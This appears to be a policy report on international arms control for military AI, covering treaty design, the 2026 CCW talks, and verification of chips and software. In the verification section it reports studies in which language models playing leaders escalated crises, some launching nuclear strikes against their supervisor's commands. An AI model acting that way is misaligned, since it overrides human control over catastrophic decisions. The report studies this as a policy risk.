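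The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the fleets of five powers, was one of the most ambitious arms agreements ever made, but its members broke it repeatedly. Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20 percent larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers were each about 3,000 tons over the 33,000-ton limit. The effect of the START treaty of 1991 is harder to judge. It cut the nuclear warheads it covered by about 40 percent, but the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time and might have cut its forces anyway.

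If an army was already careful, its compliance with the US Political Declaration on military AI is little evidence that the declaration restrained it. Better evidence would be a treaty leading an army to cancel a programme it had already funded.

Later researchers tried to separate the effect of treaties from the choice to join them. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments were more likely to follow it than countries that had not. In 2005, Jana von Stein adjusted for the conditions that led countries to accept the rule and found that little of the effect remained. At least one arms control study is more encouraging. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated in 2016 how inclined each state was to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and after adjusting for this they still found that members were less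 likely to seek nuclear weapons.

The broadest evidence is discouraging. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties and concluded that treaties had mostly failed to achieve their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to improve results in other fields, including security. The studies differed greatly in method and subject, and few concerned weapons, so they cannot be used to estimate an AI treaty's chances of success. They are still evidence against the idea that a treaty will change behaviour merely because many states have joined it.

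Demanding terms may deter fewer states than diplomats fear. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, a statistical study of environmental agreements by Bernauer, found that more specific obligations reduced ratifications only slightly, and the difference could be due to chance. Monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect either, while offers of assistance raised participation substantially. If this held for weapons, drafters could make an AI protocol strict without losing many members, and could attract poorer states by offering them help. But a specific obligation isn't necessarily a burdensome one, and few environmental rules require a government to give up something it might need in a war.

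According to Harstad's survey, however, nearly every country has joined the Paris Agreement, even though the standard climate version of the participation model predicts that no more than three countries will join an agreement. One explanation is that Paris lets each country set its own pledge, and modest agreements attract more members. An AI treaty that let each state set its own commitments could attract nearly every state but do little to slow the race.

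### Models of a race to build AI

Some researchers have modelled AI races, though usually between developers rather than armies. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) imagined several teams that each wanted to build the first very powerful AI and could gain speed by neglecting safety. The danger generally grew with the number of teams and their hostility to one another. It also grew when the teams knew more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small risk might put it in front. Voluntary information exchanges could therefore make a race more dangerous, although their supporters usually expect them to calm it. This is less of a problem if states also agree on what to do with the information.

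The Anh Han and colleagues came closer to the question of optional treaties in 2022, with a model in which developers racing for a lead can either go their own way or agree with others to act safely. Those who break the agreement face a penalty from their partners or from an institution. This arrangement gave good results in all the short races they examined. Punishing every risky developer, whether or not it had made a promise, sometimes did harm by suppressing useful innovation.

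The result supports optional protocols more than political declarations, because it depends on a penalty for anyone who joins and then cheats. That penalty is the hardest part to reproduce between states. Nobody can fine the United States or China the way a government can fine a company that breaks its word, and each can veto Security Council action against it.

### The terms on which states can leave

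Under most treaties a member can give notice and, once the notice has run out, do legally what would have been a violation before. Barrett's article on the international commons concludes that a treaty which cannot deter states from leaving has little use for rules on compliance. Drafters can control how long a treaty lasts and how a state may leave it early, and they have combined these terms in several ways:

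| Treaty | Duration | How a member could leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years' notice, with no reason required | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then indefinite | Three months' notice, citing supreme interests | Still in force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
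| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Indefinite | Six months' notice, citing supreme interests | The United States left in 2002 |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, renewable for five at a time | Six months' notice, citing supreme interests | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, with an extension of up to five | Three months' notice, citing supreme interests | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; expired in 2026 |

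A state withdrawing from a treaty under a "supreme interests" clause has to name extraordinary events, related to the treaty's subject, that have endangered those interests, but it decides for itself whether they have. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, President George W. Bush said that the treaty prevented the country from building defences against terrorists and rogue states. Russia called the withdrawal a mistake but could not stop it. Having to give a reason may still embarrass a government with a poor excuse.

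A fixed term lets states promise more because they know when the promise will end, and it forces them to reconsider limits that technology may have made obsolete. But the treaty can lapse before a replacement is in force. START expired in December 2009 and New START did not enter into force until February 2011, so for fourteen months the United States and Russia had no treaty inspections of each other's long-range nuclear forces. An indefinite treaty avoids such gaps but may keep outdated limits in place until a state withdraws.

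Short terms have another drawback. In Harstad's climate models, countries invest too little in clean technology just before new talks, because a country that can cut emissions cheaply will have to accept a tighter limit. Long commitments reduce this problem, but the best term gets shorter as the future becomes less certain. AI is about as uncertain as any technology that states have tried to control, which favours short terms. But a state that expects talks on drone numbers in two years has a good reason to build drones now, so that it can bargain from a higher starting point.

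A treaty's formal terms matter only if states use them. Russia stopped complying with parts of New START without withdrawing from it. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, recount that Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and announced in February 2023 that it was suspending its participation, mainly because of Western support for Ukraine. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers. Suspension gave Russia much of the freedom it would have gained by withdrawing, without the notice period.

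### An agreement on AI that ends after five years

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) applies this history to a possible cap on the computing power used to train AI. The scenario assumes that China and the members of NATO sign, that some less capable states stay outside, and that no member can switch off another's computers. Members would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

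Finke reviews these treaties along with several others, including the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties, and finds that none sets conditions for ending once it has succeeded. They mostly provide for a member that wants to leave early. For a cap on AI, success is the more important case, because most supporters want development to resume once it is safe.

Defining "safe" in advance is hard. An absence of accidents would be easy to check, but accidents might stay rare because the cap was working, and anyone who wanted the cap to continue could stage an accident. Members could leave the decision to end the cap to a council of experts, but might then refuse to accept its view of the risks. A fixed end date is clear and familiar but has no connection to how dangerous AI is when the date arrives. Companies that expected the cap to lapse could also spend the final months preparing to race.

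Finke therefore recommends a combination:

1. The agreement runs for five years with its limits already in force.
2. During that time a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. They must cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society.
3. If the members cannot agree on the conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
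4. A member may withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

The five years give researchers time to find out what safety requires. The members have to approve the conditions themselves because Finke expects them to disagree about how dangerous AI is and fears that the organisation alone might set conditions that are too lax or too strict. The third step is weak because, if extending the agreement requires unanimity, a state that wants it to end only has to keep disagreeing, much as one state can block a treaty that needs all ten. Finke suggests that approval from a chosen group of members might be enough.

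Finke allows withdrawal only because a state outside the agreement might catch up, and would have no withdrawal clause if every state that could build such AI had joined. The four-month withdrawal period is based on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far. If an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips to match the members, the members would need to be free to respond before it finished building. The period is shorter than in about seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites.

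The last recommendation, a ban on leaving, rests partly on the "relative success" of the Washington Naval Treaty, which is a doubtful example. Members had to stay until the end of 1936, but several cheated before then, and Japan gave notice almost as soon as it could. A state that wants to leave but is barred from doing so may just cheat instead.

Short notice protects members from a fast-moving outsider, but it also leaves them less protected from each other than long notice would, a drawback that Finke's scenario plays down. In the example of four states, a member that cheats in secret gets 3 until the others react. If it has to announce its departure and keep holding back while the others prepare, they can all stop holding back on the same day, and it gains nothing by leaving.

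Construction times are no guide to how much notice a state should have to give before leaving a treaty on autonomous weapons. An army could keep drones that need a human operator's approval for each attack, with software ready to remove that requirement. It could install the software within days of leaving the treaty. Its rivals could do the same, so even a few weeks' notice might be enough for rivals to keep up in peacetime. A government planning a surprise attack would not give notice at all. A protocol attached to the CCW would at least come under that treaty's rule that no state can leave in the middle of a war, unless the protocol's drafters changed it.

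## Whether bodies governed by veto or consensus can agree

States can choose whether to join a protocol only once it exists. The CCW decides by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision, including the adoption of a protocol, by objecting. In the Security Council, only the five permanent members have that power. Both bodies discussed military AI in the second half of November 2026, and neither agreed on a binding limit.

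### How the CCW mandate weakened

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and had to settle what the expert group on autonomous weapons would do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the group to negotiate a draft protocol within a year. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a slower plan that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru put forward in October. It allowed fifteen days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end.

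Procedural decisions also need consensus, so an opponent can use up much of a conference without ever arguing about weapons. Russia began by objecting to the agenda, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates got round its veto by meeting informally (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). Russia had forced the annual CCW meeting of November 2024 to proceed informally too, by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure unless observers' participation was restricted (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). In 2025 the parties skipped the general debate and finished their annual meeting in 31 minutes, by Reaching Critical Will's count.

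The mandate then shrank over about thirty-six hours. The sequence below comes from Løvold, who writes for a newsletter from Lex International, a group that wants a treaty.

| When | What the expert group would do |
|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments", with all these words in dispute |
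| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was, since the CCW is itself a framework to which states attach protocols. The later changes were easier to understand. Dropping "protocol" left open whether the result would be legally binding, because diplomats use "instrument" for both treaties and guidelines, and dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" removed the clearest sign of what the instrument would contain.

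Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate". Its head of delegation reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations, which other delegates suspected was a tactic. A diplomat who can blame superiors at home does not have to defend a refusal, and the people the other delegates would need to persuade are not in the room. The United States focused on timing and legal form, proposing five more years of discussion about optional guidelines.

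Campaigners mostly blamed these two governments, and the news reports support them but also name other countries. Stanciuc relays a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Of these seven countries, only Israel had voted against a General Assembly resolution three weeks earlier that urged the CCW to start negotiations. The others had little need to refuse openly while Russia was doing so.

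### How many states wanted a treaty

Estimates of support vary widely because they measure different things. More than seventy states were ready in August to negotiate from the expert group's text, and Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of them as CCW parties. Halfway through the conference, the campaign recorded 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, a figure Jurist repeats. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, puts the number pushing for new law at more than 100. The campaign's total of 130 supporters must include some states outside the CCW, which has only 128 parties.

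Support was widest in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where 163 states voted on 29 October 2026 for the resolution urging negotiations, five opposed it and nine abstained. At the same stage in 2025, 156 states backed a milder text, which according to Stop Killer Robots (2025) asked only for work "with a view to future negotiation". But the 2026 resolution called for "an instrument" without requiring it to be binding, so a government that preferred guidelines could still vote for it.

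The count of 98 is probably the best guide to the conference, although it includes both firm supporters and states that were only willing to talk. If all 98 were CCW parties, they made up about three-quarters of the membership. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a conference adopts a treaty by a two-thirds vote unless it chooses another rule. The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so a three-quarters majority could not adopt anything if another party objected.

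### What the parties agreed to do by 2028

Assessments of the result differ sharply. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the talks, called it a significant step forward in a press release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). According to the Associated Press, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it an achievement but conceded that others might see the glass as half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

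The expert group's earlier mandates help in judging between them. Under the 2021 mandate (reprinted in United Nations, 2022), the group was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 the parties asked for "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025), and now they have asked for the instrument itself. The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one but not as far as Schialer's draft. Nothing obliges the parties to adopt the text, but the experts do have to produce one, so Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, went too far when he complained that states had agreed it was enough "to just talk about the issue".

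The verb may also matter less than the dispute over it suggests. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted the binding treaty the committee had drafted. But that mandate named a convention as its goal, so losing "protocol" in Geneva was probably a bigger setback than losing "negotiate".

The expert group will draft provisions in 2027 and 2028 and recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties will then decide which to adopt. An opponent can therefore object to the text in the group, to the recommendation and to the final decision. If the parties adopted a protocol in 2028, twenty states would have to accept it before it entered into force. The CCW's last two protocols each took about three years to enter into force. At that pace, a new one would do so around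 2031.

### Why a consensus rule favours the state that wants nothing

A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Stop Killer Robots had advised states beforehand to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol, but the majority accepted such a mandate. Russia would have lost nothing if the meeting had ended without a decision, so it had no reason to offer a concession in return.

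Russia's reason for blocking the talks is less obvious, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. Russia could have let the others write one and declined to join. It may have expected a protocol to make its weapons look illegitimate, or the rule to become customary law over time. Whatever its motive, Russia's ability to block the talks is a serious weakness in the case for optional protocols. Supporters expect states to agree more easily when they are free to decline, but a consensus rule also lets a state stop others from binding themselves.

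The consensus rule reassures military powers that nobody will outvote them, which is partly why the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the CCW. A text adopted over their objections would not bind them anyway. But consensus has produced little law. The Guardian, in Bot Mutiny's summary, reports that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons for thirty years. That leaves out the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, which is mostly about clearing up after the fighting. The parties last restricted the use of a weapon in 1996, when they tightened the rules on mines.

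### The Security Council's record

The Security Council may find it no easier than the CCW to agree on military AI, even though only five states can block a Council decision alone. If each of the CCW's 128 parties had a 1 percent chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others, the proposal would fail 72 percent of the time. For the Council's five permanent members to block proposals as often, each would need a 23 percent chance of objecting. On military AI, the chance is probably much higher than that, because these five have large armed forces and a strong interest in keeping their options open.

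Britain convened the UN Security Council's first debate on AI on 18 July 2023. Russia questioned whether the Council should discuss AI and said that specialised bodies were already dealing with it. The expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is such a body, and Russia has since obstructed the CCW too. The United States held another AI debate in December 2024, near the end of the Biden administration. South Korea convened a third in September 2025, at which an American official rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally.

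Four Council members followed in December 2025 with the cautious statement that the Stimson Center discusses. António Guterres addressed the Council again on 24 November 2026, three days after the Geneva conference ended, and asked for cooperation on guardrails. These meetings have given AI companies, scientists and governments a prominent place to describe the danger, but the Council has still not adopted a resolution devoted to AI. Its closest step was an October 2024 statement on scientific developments in general, in which members promised to follow such advances more systematically.

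The UN Security Council recently failed to agree on an arms control measure in another field. In April 2024 the United States and Japan proposed a resolution urging states not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, which the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already prohibits. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. If the Council cannot reaffirm a rule that all five permanent members accepted decades ago, it will struggle to create one for military AI, which they are still adopting.

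A veto must at least be cast in public. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate each one, usually within ten days, and invites the state that cast it to explain why. In Geneva the words disappeared from a screen in a closed meeting, so outsiders depend on what delegates told reporters afterwards. A government that cares about its reputation would find it much easier to refuse in a closed meeting.

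The Council also lacks structured technical advice on AI, as New York University's *Aware but Unwired* pointed out. It can consult the International Atomic Energy Agency on nuclear questions, but the scientific panel on AI that the UN created in 2025 covers only non-military uses. Better advice on military AI would help the Council tell real dangers from marketing claims. It would do less to prevent vetoes, since a lack of technical information was not why Russia opposed the resolution on space.

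The Council has also never carried out its duty under Article 26 of the UN Charter to draw up plans, with the help of the Military Staff Committee, for "a system for the regulation of armaments". It set up a commission on conventional weapons in 1947, but the Cold War paralysed the commission and the UN dissolved it in 1952. Costa Rica used its presidency of the Council in 2008 to hold a debate on Article 26, but no plan followed.

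A plan for military AI under Article 26 would suit an optional arrangement quite well, because the Security Council would submit it to the UN's members, who could then decide whether to turn it into a treaty. This would avoid the complaint that fifteen governments were making law for everyone. But the permanent members could veto the plan, and the Military Staff Committee, which would advise on limiting the weapons, consists of those members' chiefs of staff, who want them.

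### Ways round an objector

States have escaped this kind of deadlock before, in several ways.

| Treaty | How its supporters got round the deadlock | Important states that stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated it alone, then opened it to others | France, China |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | India blocked it in Geneva, and the General Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3 | India and Pakistan never signed; the United States and China have not ratified |
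| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Willing states negotiated outside the UN, under rules that allowed a vote | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus, and the General Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3 | Russia and India never signed; the United States signed but dropped plans to ratify |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | The General Assembly called a conference that could vote | Every state with nuclear weapons |

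All five routes produced a treaty, while the CCW has not produced one on autonomous weapons. But each treaty left out states whose restraint mattered. Those states stayed out for reasons other than the consensus rule, and abandoning the rule did not lead them to join.

Of these routes, the General Assembly offers the widest membership. About a third of UN members are outside the CCW, and most of those have never had a vote on its mandates. No state has a veto in the Assembly, and a resolution could set up a negotiating conference with rules that allow voting. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* notes that the Assembly operates more flexibly than the CCW and that regional groups from Latin America to Africa have issued joint calls for regulation. Bruun and colleagues describe how discussion of autonomous weapons spread from Geneva to New York in 2025.

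The 163 states might not all vote for such a conference, however. They asked the CCW to negotiate, and some of them want the talks there because the military powers are members. When the Assembly voted in 2016 to start negotiations on banning nuclear weapons, 113 states were in favour and 35 against, and most of the opponents then stayed away from the negotiations.

The cybercrime convention offers a more hopeful precedent. The Assembly approved its mandate by only 79 votes to 60, over American and European opposition, but the opponents joined the talks because they did not want Russia and its allies to write the treaty without them. The Assembly adopted the final text without a vote. A similar mandate on autonomous weapons might bring Britain, France or Japan into talks, since they would prefer a mild treaty to a strict one. The United States might also join, but it could weaken the text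 and then decline to ratify it.

A process outside the UN gives its organisers more control. In 1997 the United States asked for exceptions to the mine treaty, including one for the Korean peninsula. The other negotiators refused, so the treaty kept its complete ban and the United States did not join. A conference on autonomous weapons could also refuse exceptions to the ban on weapons that target people, even if that kept a major country out. It would need governments willing to host it, pay for it and withstand pressure from allies.

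No separate process has yet begun outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Amnesty International UK reported after the failed review conference of 2021 that campaigners thought one might be necessary, and that ministers from Austria and New Zealand had called for new law. In 2026 both countries were among the seven that asked the CCW to negotiate. Their reluctance to move the talks elsewhere probably weakened their bargaining position, because Russia had little reason to fear that they would do so. The new mandate may delay a move further, since hesitant governments can now argue for letting the experts finish in 2028.

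The REAIM summits are held outside the UN, but they produce only declarations. Just Security reports that Kenya will host the fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027, although some had expected the series to end in A Coruña. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* suggests that the American and Chinese refusals in A Coruña made other countries hesitate. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government fears that restraint will give a less careful enemy an advantage.

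A small group of powers avoids that problem if it includes those that do most of what the treaty would restrict. The three governments that wrote the Partial Test Ban Treaty finished in less than two weeks, after years of deadlock in larger meetings. They had the most weapons to test, so their agreement removed most of the fallout. But France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Neither wanted to accept a rule that three established nuclear powers had written to suit themselves.

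A small group looks like the best route to an agreement on nuclear launch, because only nine states have nuclear weapons and two of them could start. A small group suits drones much less well, because Turkey, Iran, Israel and Ukraine all make combat drones and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not restrain any of them. The states most likely to suffer from such weapons would also have no say in the agreement.

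### Approval at home

Even after governments agree on a treaty, the US Constitution lets the president ratify it only if two-thirds of the senators present consent, so 34 senators can defeat it when all 100 vote. In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48, leaving it 19 short of the 67 it needed. The Senate approved New START in 2010 with 71 votes, after the Obama administration had promised large sums to modernise nuclear weapons.

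The United States can take many years to approve a treaty even when its armed forces give up nothing. The Pentagon had already renounced lasers designed to blind people when the CCW's parties banned them in 1995. President Clinton sent that protocol to the Senate in January 1997, and the Senate consented in September 2008. A protocol on autonomous weapons that took as long would become American law around 2040, and its definitions would probably be obsolete by then.

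Other countries have similar obstacles. Russia's parliament delayed the second START treaty for four years after the US Senate approved it, then attached conditions that the United States never met, so the treaty did not enter into force. Public opinion is probably a smaller barrier than legislatures. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2026, 94 percent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. However, the institute campaigns for such a treaty, and respondents who support it may not care enough to change their vote.

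An American president has few ways other than a treaty to make a binding promise about weapons. A 1961 law forbids the government to commit the country to a militarily significant arms limit except by treaty or with new legislation. Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement on strategic weapons by legislation, which takes a majority in both houses. A political declaration needs no vote in Congress, so even a president who favours restraint has a strong reason to choose a non-binding form, and foreign negotiators who want the United States to take part have the same reason to offer one.

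The final draft of the 2015 Paris climate agreement said that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emissions cuts. The American delegation insisted on "should", because a new legal duty to cut emissions might have required the Senate's consent. President Obama then joined the agreement on his own authority, and President Trump has since withdrawn from it twice in the same way. The Senate's consent might not have prevented those withdrawals. President Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking the Senate, which had approved it by 88 votes to 2 thirty years earlier, in 1972.

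## Whether compliance can be checked

Before senators approve an arms treaty, they usually want to know whether the other side could cheat in secret. Supporters of the START treaties could answer this fairly well, because long-range missiles are large and each side could photograph the other's from satellites and send inspectors to count them. Inspectors have much less to look at when checking military AI.

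### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a hard case from the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked alike from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart with a detector that measured the neutrons from their different warheads.

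Nobody has a comparable detector for AI. CNAS points out that a "smart" bomb may look exactly like a "dumb" one because the difference is in the software. Inspectors can measure whether a plant has enriched uranium for a power station or for a bomb, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that permitted and prohibited computations in a data centre leave no physical traces to distinguish them. The chips that train a customer-service program can train a targeting program the following week, so inspectors have to examine civilian companies as well as armies.

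A state could also quickly update its drones' software after inspectors left, so that the drones no longer waited for an operator's approval. CNAS therefore considers even intrusive inspections a weak solution unless someone finds a way to monitor software continuously or build the limits into hardware.

Human involvement in a decision leaves the least evidence of all. A command post where an officer studies each target for several minutes can have the same screens and the same number of officers as one where an officer approves whatever the software suggests. A log of approval times would reveal the difference, but the army being inspected keeps the log and could alter it.

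### What earlier inspectors found and missed

Wasil and colleagues studied five security arrangements for technologies with both peaceful and military uses, and concluded that strong inspection powers had been vital where they existed. Their clearest example of an arrangement without such powers is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system. The Soviet Union was a party to it but ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, that employed more than 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

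Inspections do not guarantee discovery either. Iran was already under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) when an exiled opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002. The agency's inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations. Insiders and exiles gave the first warning in both cases, which is a good reason to protect whistleblowers under any agreement on AI.

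Finding a violation may also change little. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons. The other members suspended some of its rights in 2021, but Russia protected it in the Security Council. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary system for coordinating arms exports, has no inspectors, and Russia has used the consensus rule to block updates to the lists of controlled goods.

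The START treaties had the most thorough checks of the five. Under the first treaty, inspectors stayed around the clock at certain sites and examined every vehicle big enough to carry an item the treaty limited. Inspections worked between two hostile powers for years, but they depended on both continuing to let inspectors in, and Russia eventually stopped.

Wasil and colleagues also found that every agreement had to balance openness against secrecy. American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). When the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001, its ambassador objected instead that violators could still hide work at undeclared sites. AI companies have secrets at least as valuable, and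 their work is easier to hide. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to tolerate more intrusion if they come to see AI as more dangerous.

### Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

To check a pledge on nuclear launch, an inspector would want to see the software in the command centres, the written procedures and the records of exercises. A government could pass the inspection and still keep a second mode for a crisis. It could also keep the pledge literally while letting AI choose which warnings the president saw.

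Inspecting nuclear command systems for AI would expose some of a state's most sensitive secrets. Anyone who knew how launch orders travel would know how to interrupt them, so a government that feared a surprise attack would refuse to reveal this to a rival. CNAS thinks an adversary probably could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command.

Governments may not fully understand their own systems. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a later study of twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands. Both studies used general-purpose models in invented scenarios, and an army would presumably test a system far more before trusting it. But Fujimoto and Benz are right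 that nobody has a method for verifying that an advanced model will not escalate disastrously, so a state could not prove to a rival that its own model is safe in this respect.

A government could more easily show that people are still in the chain of command. In September 1983 a Soviet computer reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false. Sunlight on clouds had triggered it. A government could let foreign observers watch an exercise in which officers receive a warning, question it and pass it up, without showing them any code. The observers would learn how the crew behaved that day, which is some evidence of how the state trains its crews, but not of what the state would do in a war.

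### Limits on autonomous weapons

An inspector checking a limit on autonomous weapons would examine the weapon, its code and the records of its use. The code would be the hardest to obtain, because an enemy who knew how a drone recognises a tank could build decoys or paint real tanks to fool it. The records would help after a suspicious attack, but the attacker would hold them, and a drone that explodes on its target destroys any records on board.

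States could avoid the software problem by basing limits on features that outsiders can see. CNAS gives the example of banning all small armed drones, regardless of how autonomous they are. Some Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, whatever their warheads, because warheads were harder to check. But a drone ban would require armies to give up small armed drones that a person steers by radio as well as those that choose their own targets, and no government at war is likely to accept that.

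A treaty could also regulate behaviour that others can observe, such as how close an uncrewed warship may come to another ship. The other navy could check compliance with its own radar, without knowing how the software worked. Such rules suit peacetime encounters but offer little protection against a state that installs different software on the first day of a war.

Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to lead the development of better tools, including an agreed definition of prohibited abilities, safeguards that resist tampering, and ways to share model weights, code, training data and logs privately with inspectors. They also suggest limiting the computing power that armed forces use for AI. They suspect that computing power predicts danger better in military systems than in AI generally, and propose experiments to test this. Such limits are more promising for planning software than for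 drones, which need little computing power.

### Limits on training: finding the chips

Large-scale training is easier to check because it needs thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and use a lot of electricity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would control them in five steps:

1. Within 120 days, each member declares every cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, and moves it to a site that inspectors can reach.
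2. Members update this register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.
3. Inspectors follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre.
4. Inspectors remain at the data centres and check what the chips are doing.
5. If a member suspects a hidden site, it can ask for a challenge inspection at short notice.

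The third step looks the most practical. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. In the August 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories made nearly all the main processors for AI chips. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would have to watch more factories over time.

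Finding the chips that companies and governments already own is harder. An H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, and a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much as a small city. Satellites can see the power lines, the substations and the heat. A government might disguise such a site as an aluminium smelter, which uses similar amounts of power, so Scher and colleagues would have inspectors visit the smelters too. Smaller clusters are much easier to hide:

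| H100 chips in a hidden cluster | How easily others could find it | Time to reach the draft's ceiling on training |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably, with intelligence services | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | With difficulty | 4 months |
| 16 | With great difficulty, though a cluster this size is legal | 2 years |

A government that hid a thousand chips could therefore exceed the limit within two weeks. It would still be far from matching the largest projects, because a run a hundred times bigger would take the same chips more than three years. The danger from small hidden clusters depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve, which is one reason the draft also restricts research.

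Sales records would help inspectors find undeclared chips, but Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure would be enough for a hundred clusters of a thousand chips each. Scher conceded in the talk that small data centres would be hard to locate, and that both the United States and China might "siphon a bit off to the side" before inspections began. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that spreading training over many small sites would make the search harder still, and suggests checking the designs of declared data centres for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

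Challenge inspections are meant to catch what these methods miss. Under the draft, a suspected country must open the site within 24 hours, and it can face up to twenty visits a year. But at first, no visit can go ahead unless the United States and China both agree, so each can veto inspections of its own territory, where the other would most want to look.

The draft models these inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is stricter. Under the convention, an accused state cannot refuse a challenge inspection, and only a three-quarters vote of the convention's council can stop one. Yet no member has ever used the procedure, perhaps because governments are reluctant to make an accusation that could prove wrong or provoke one in return.

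### Limits on training: watching the chips

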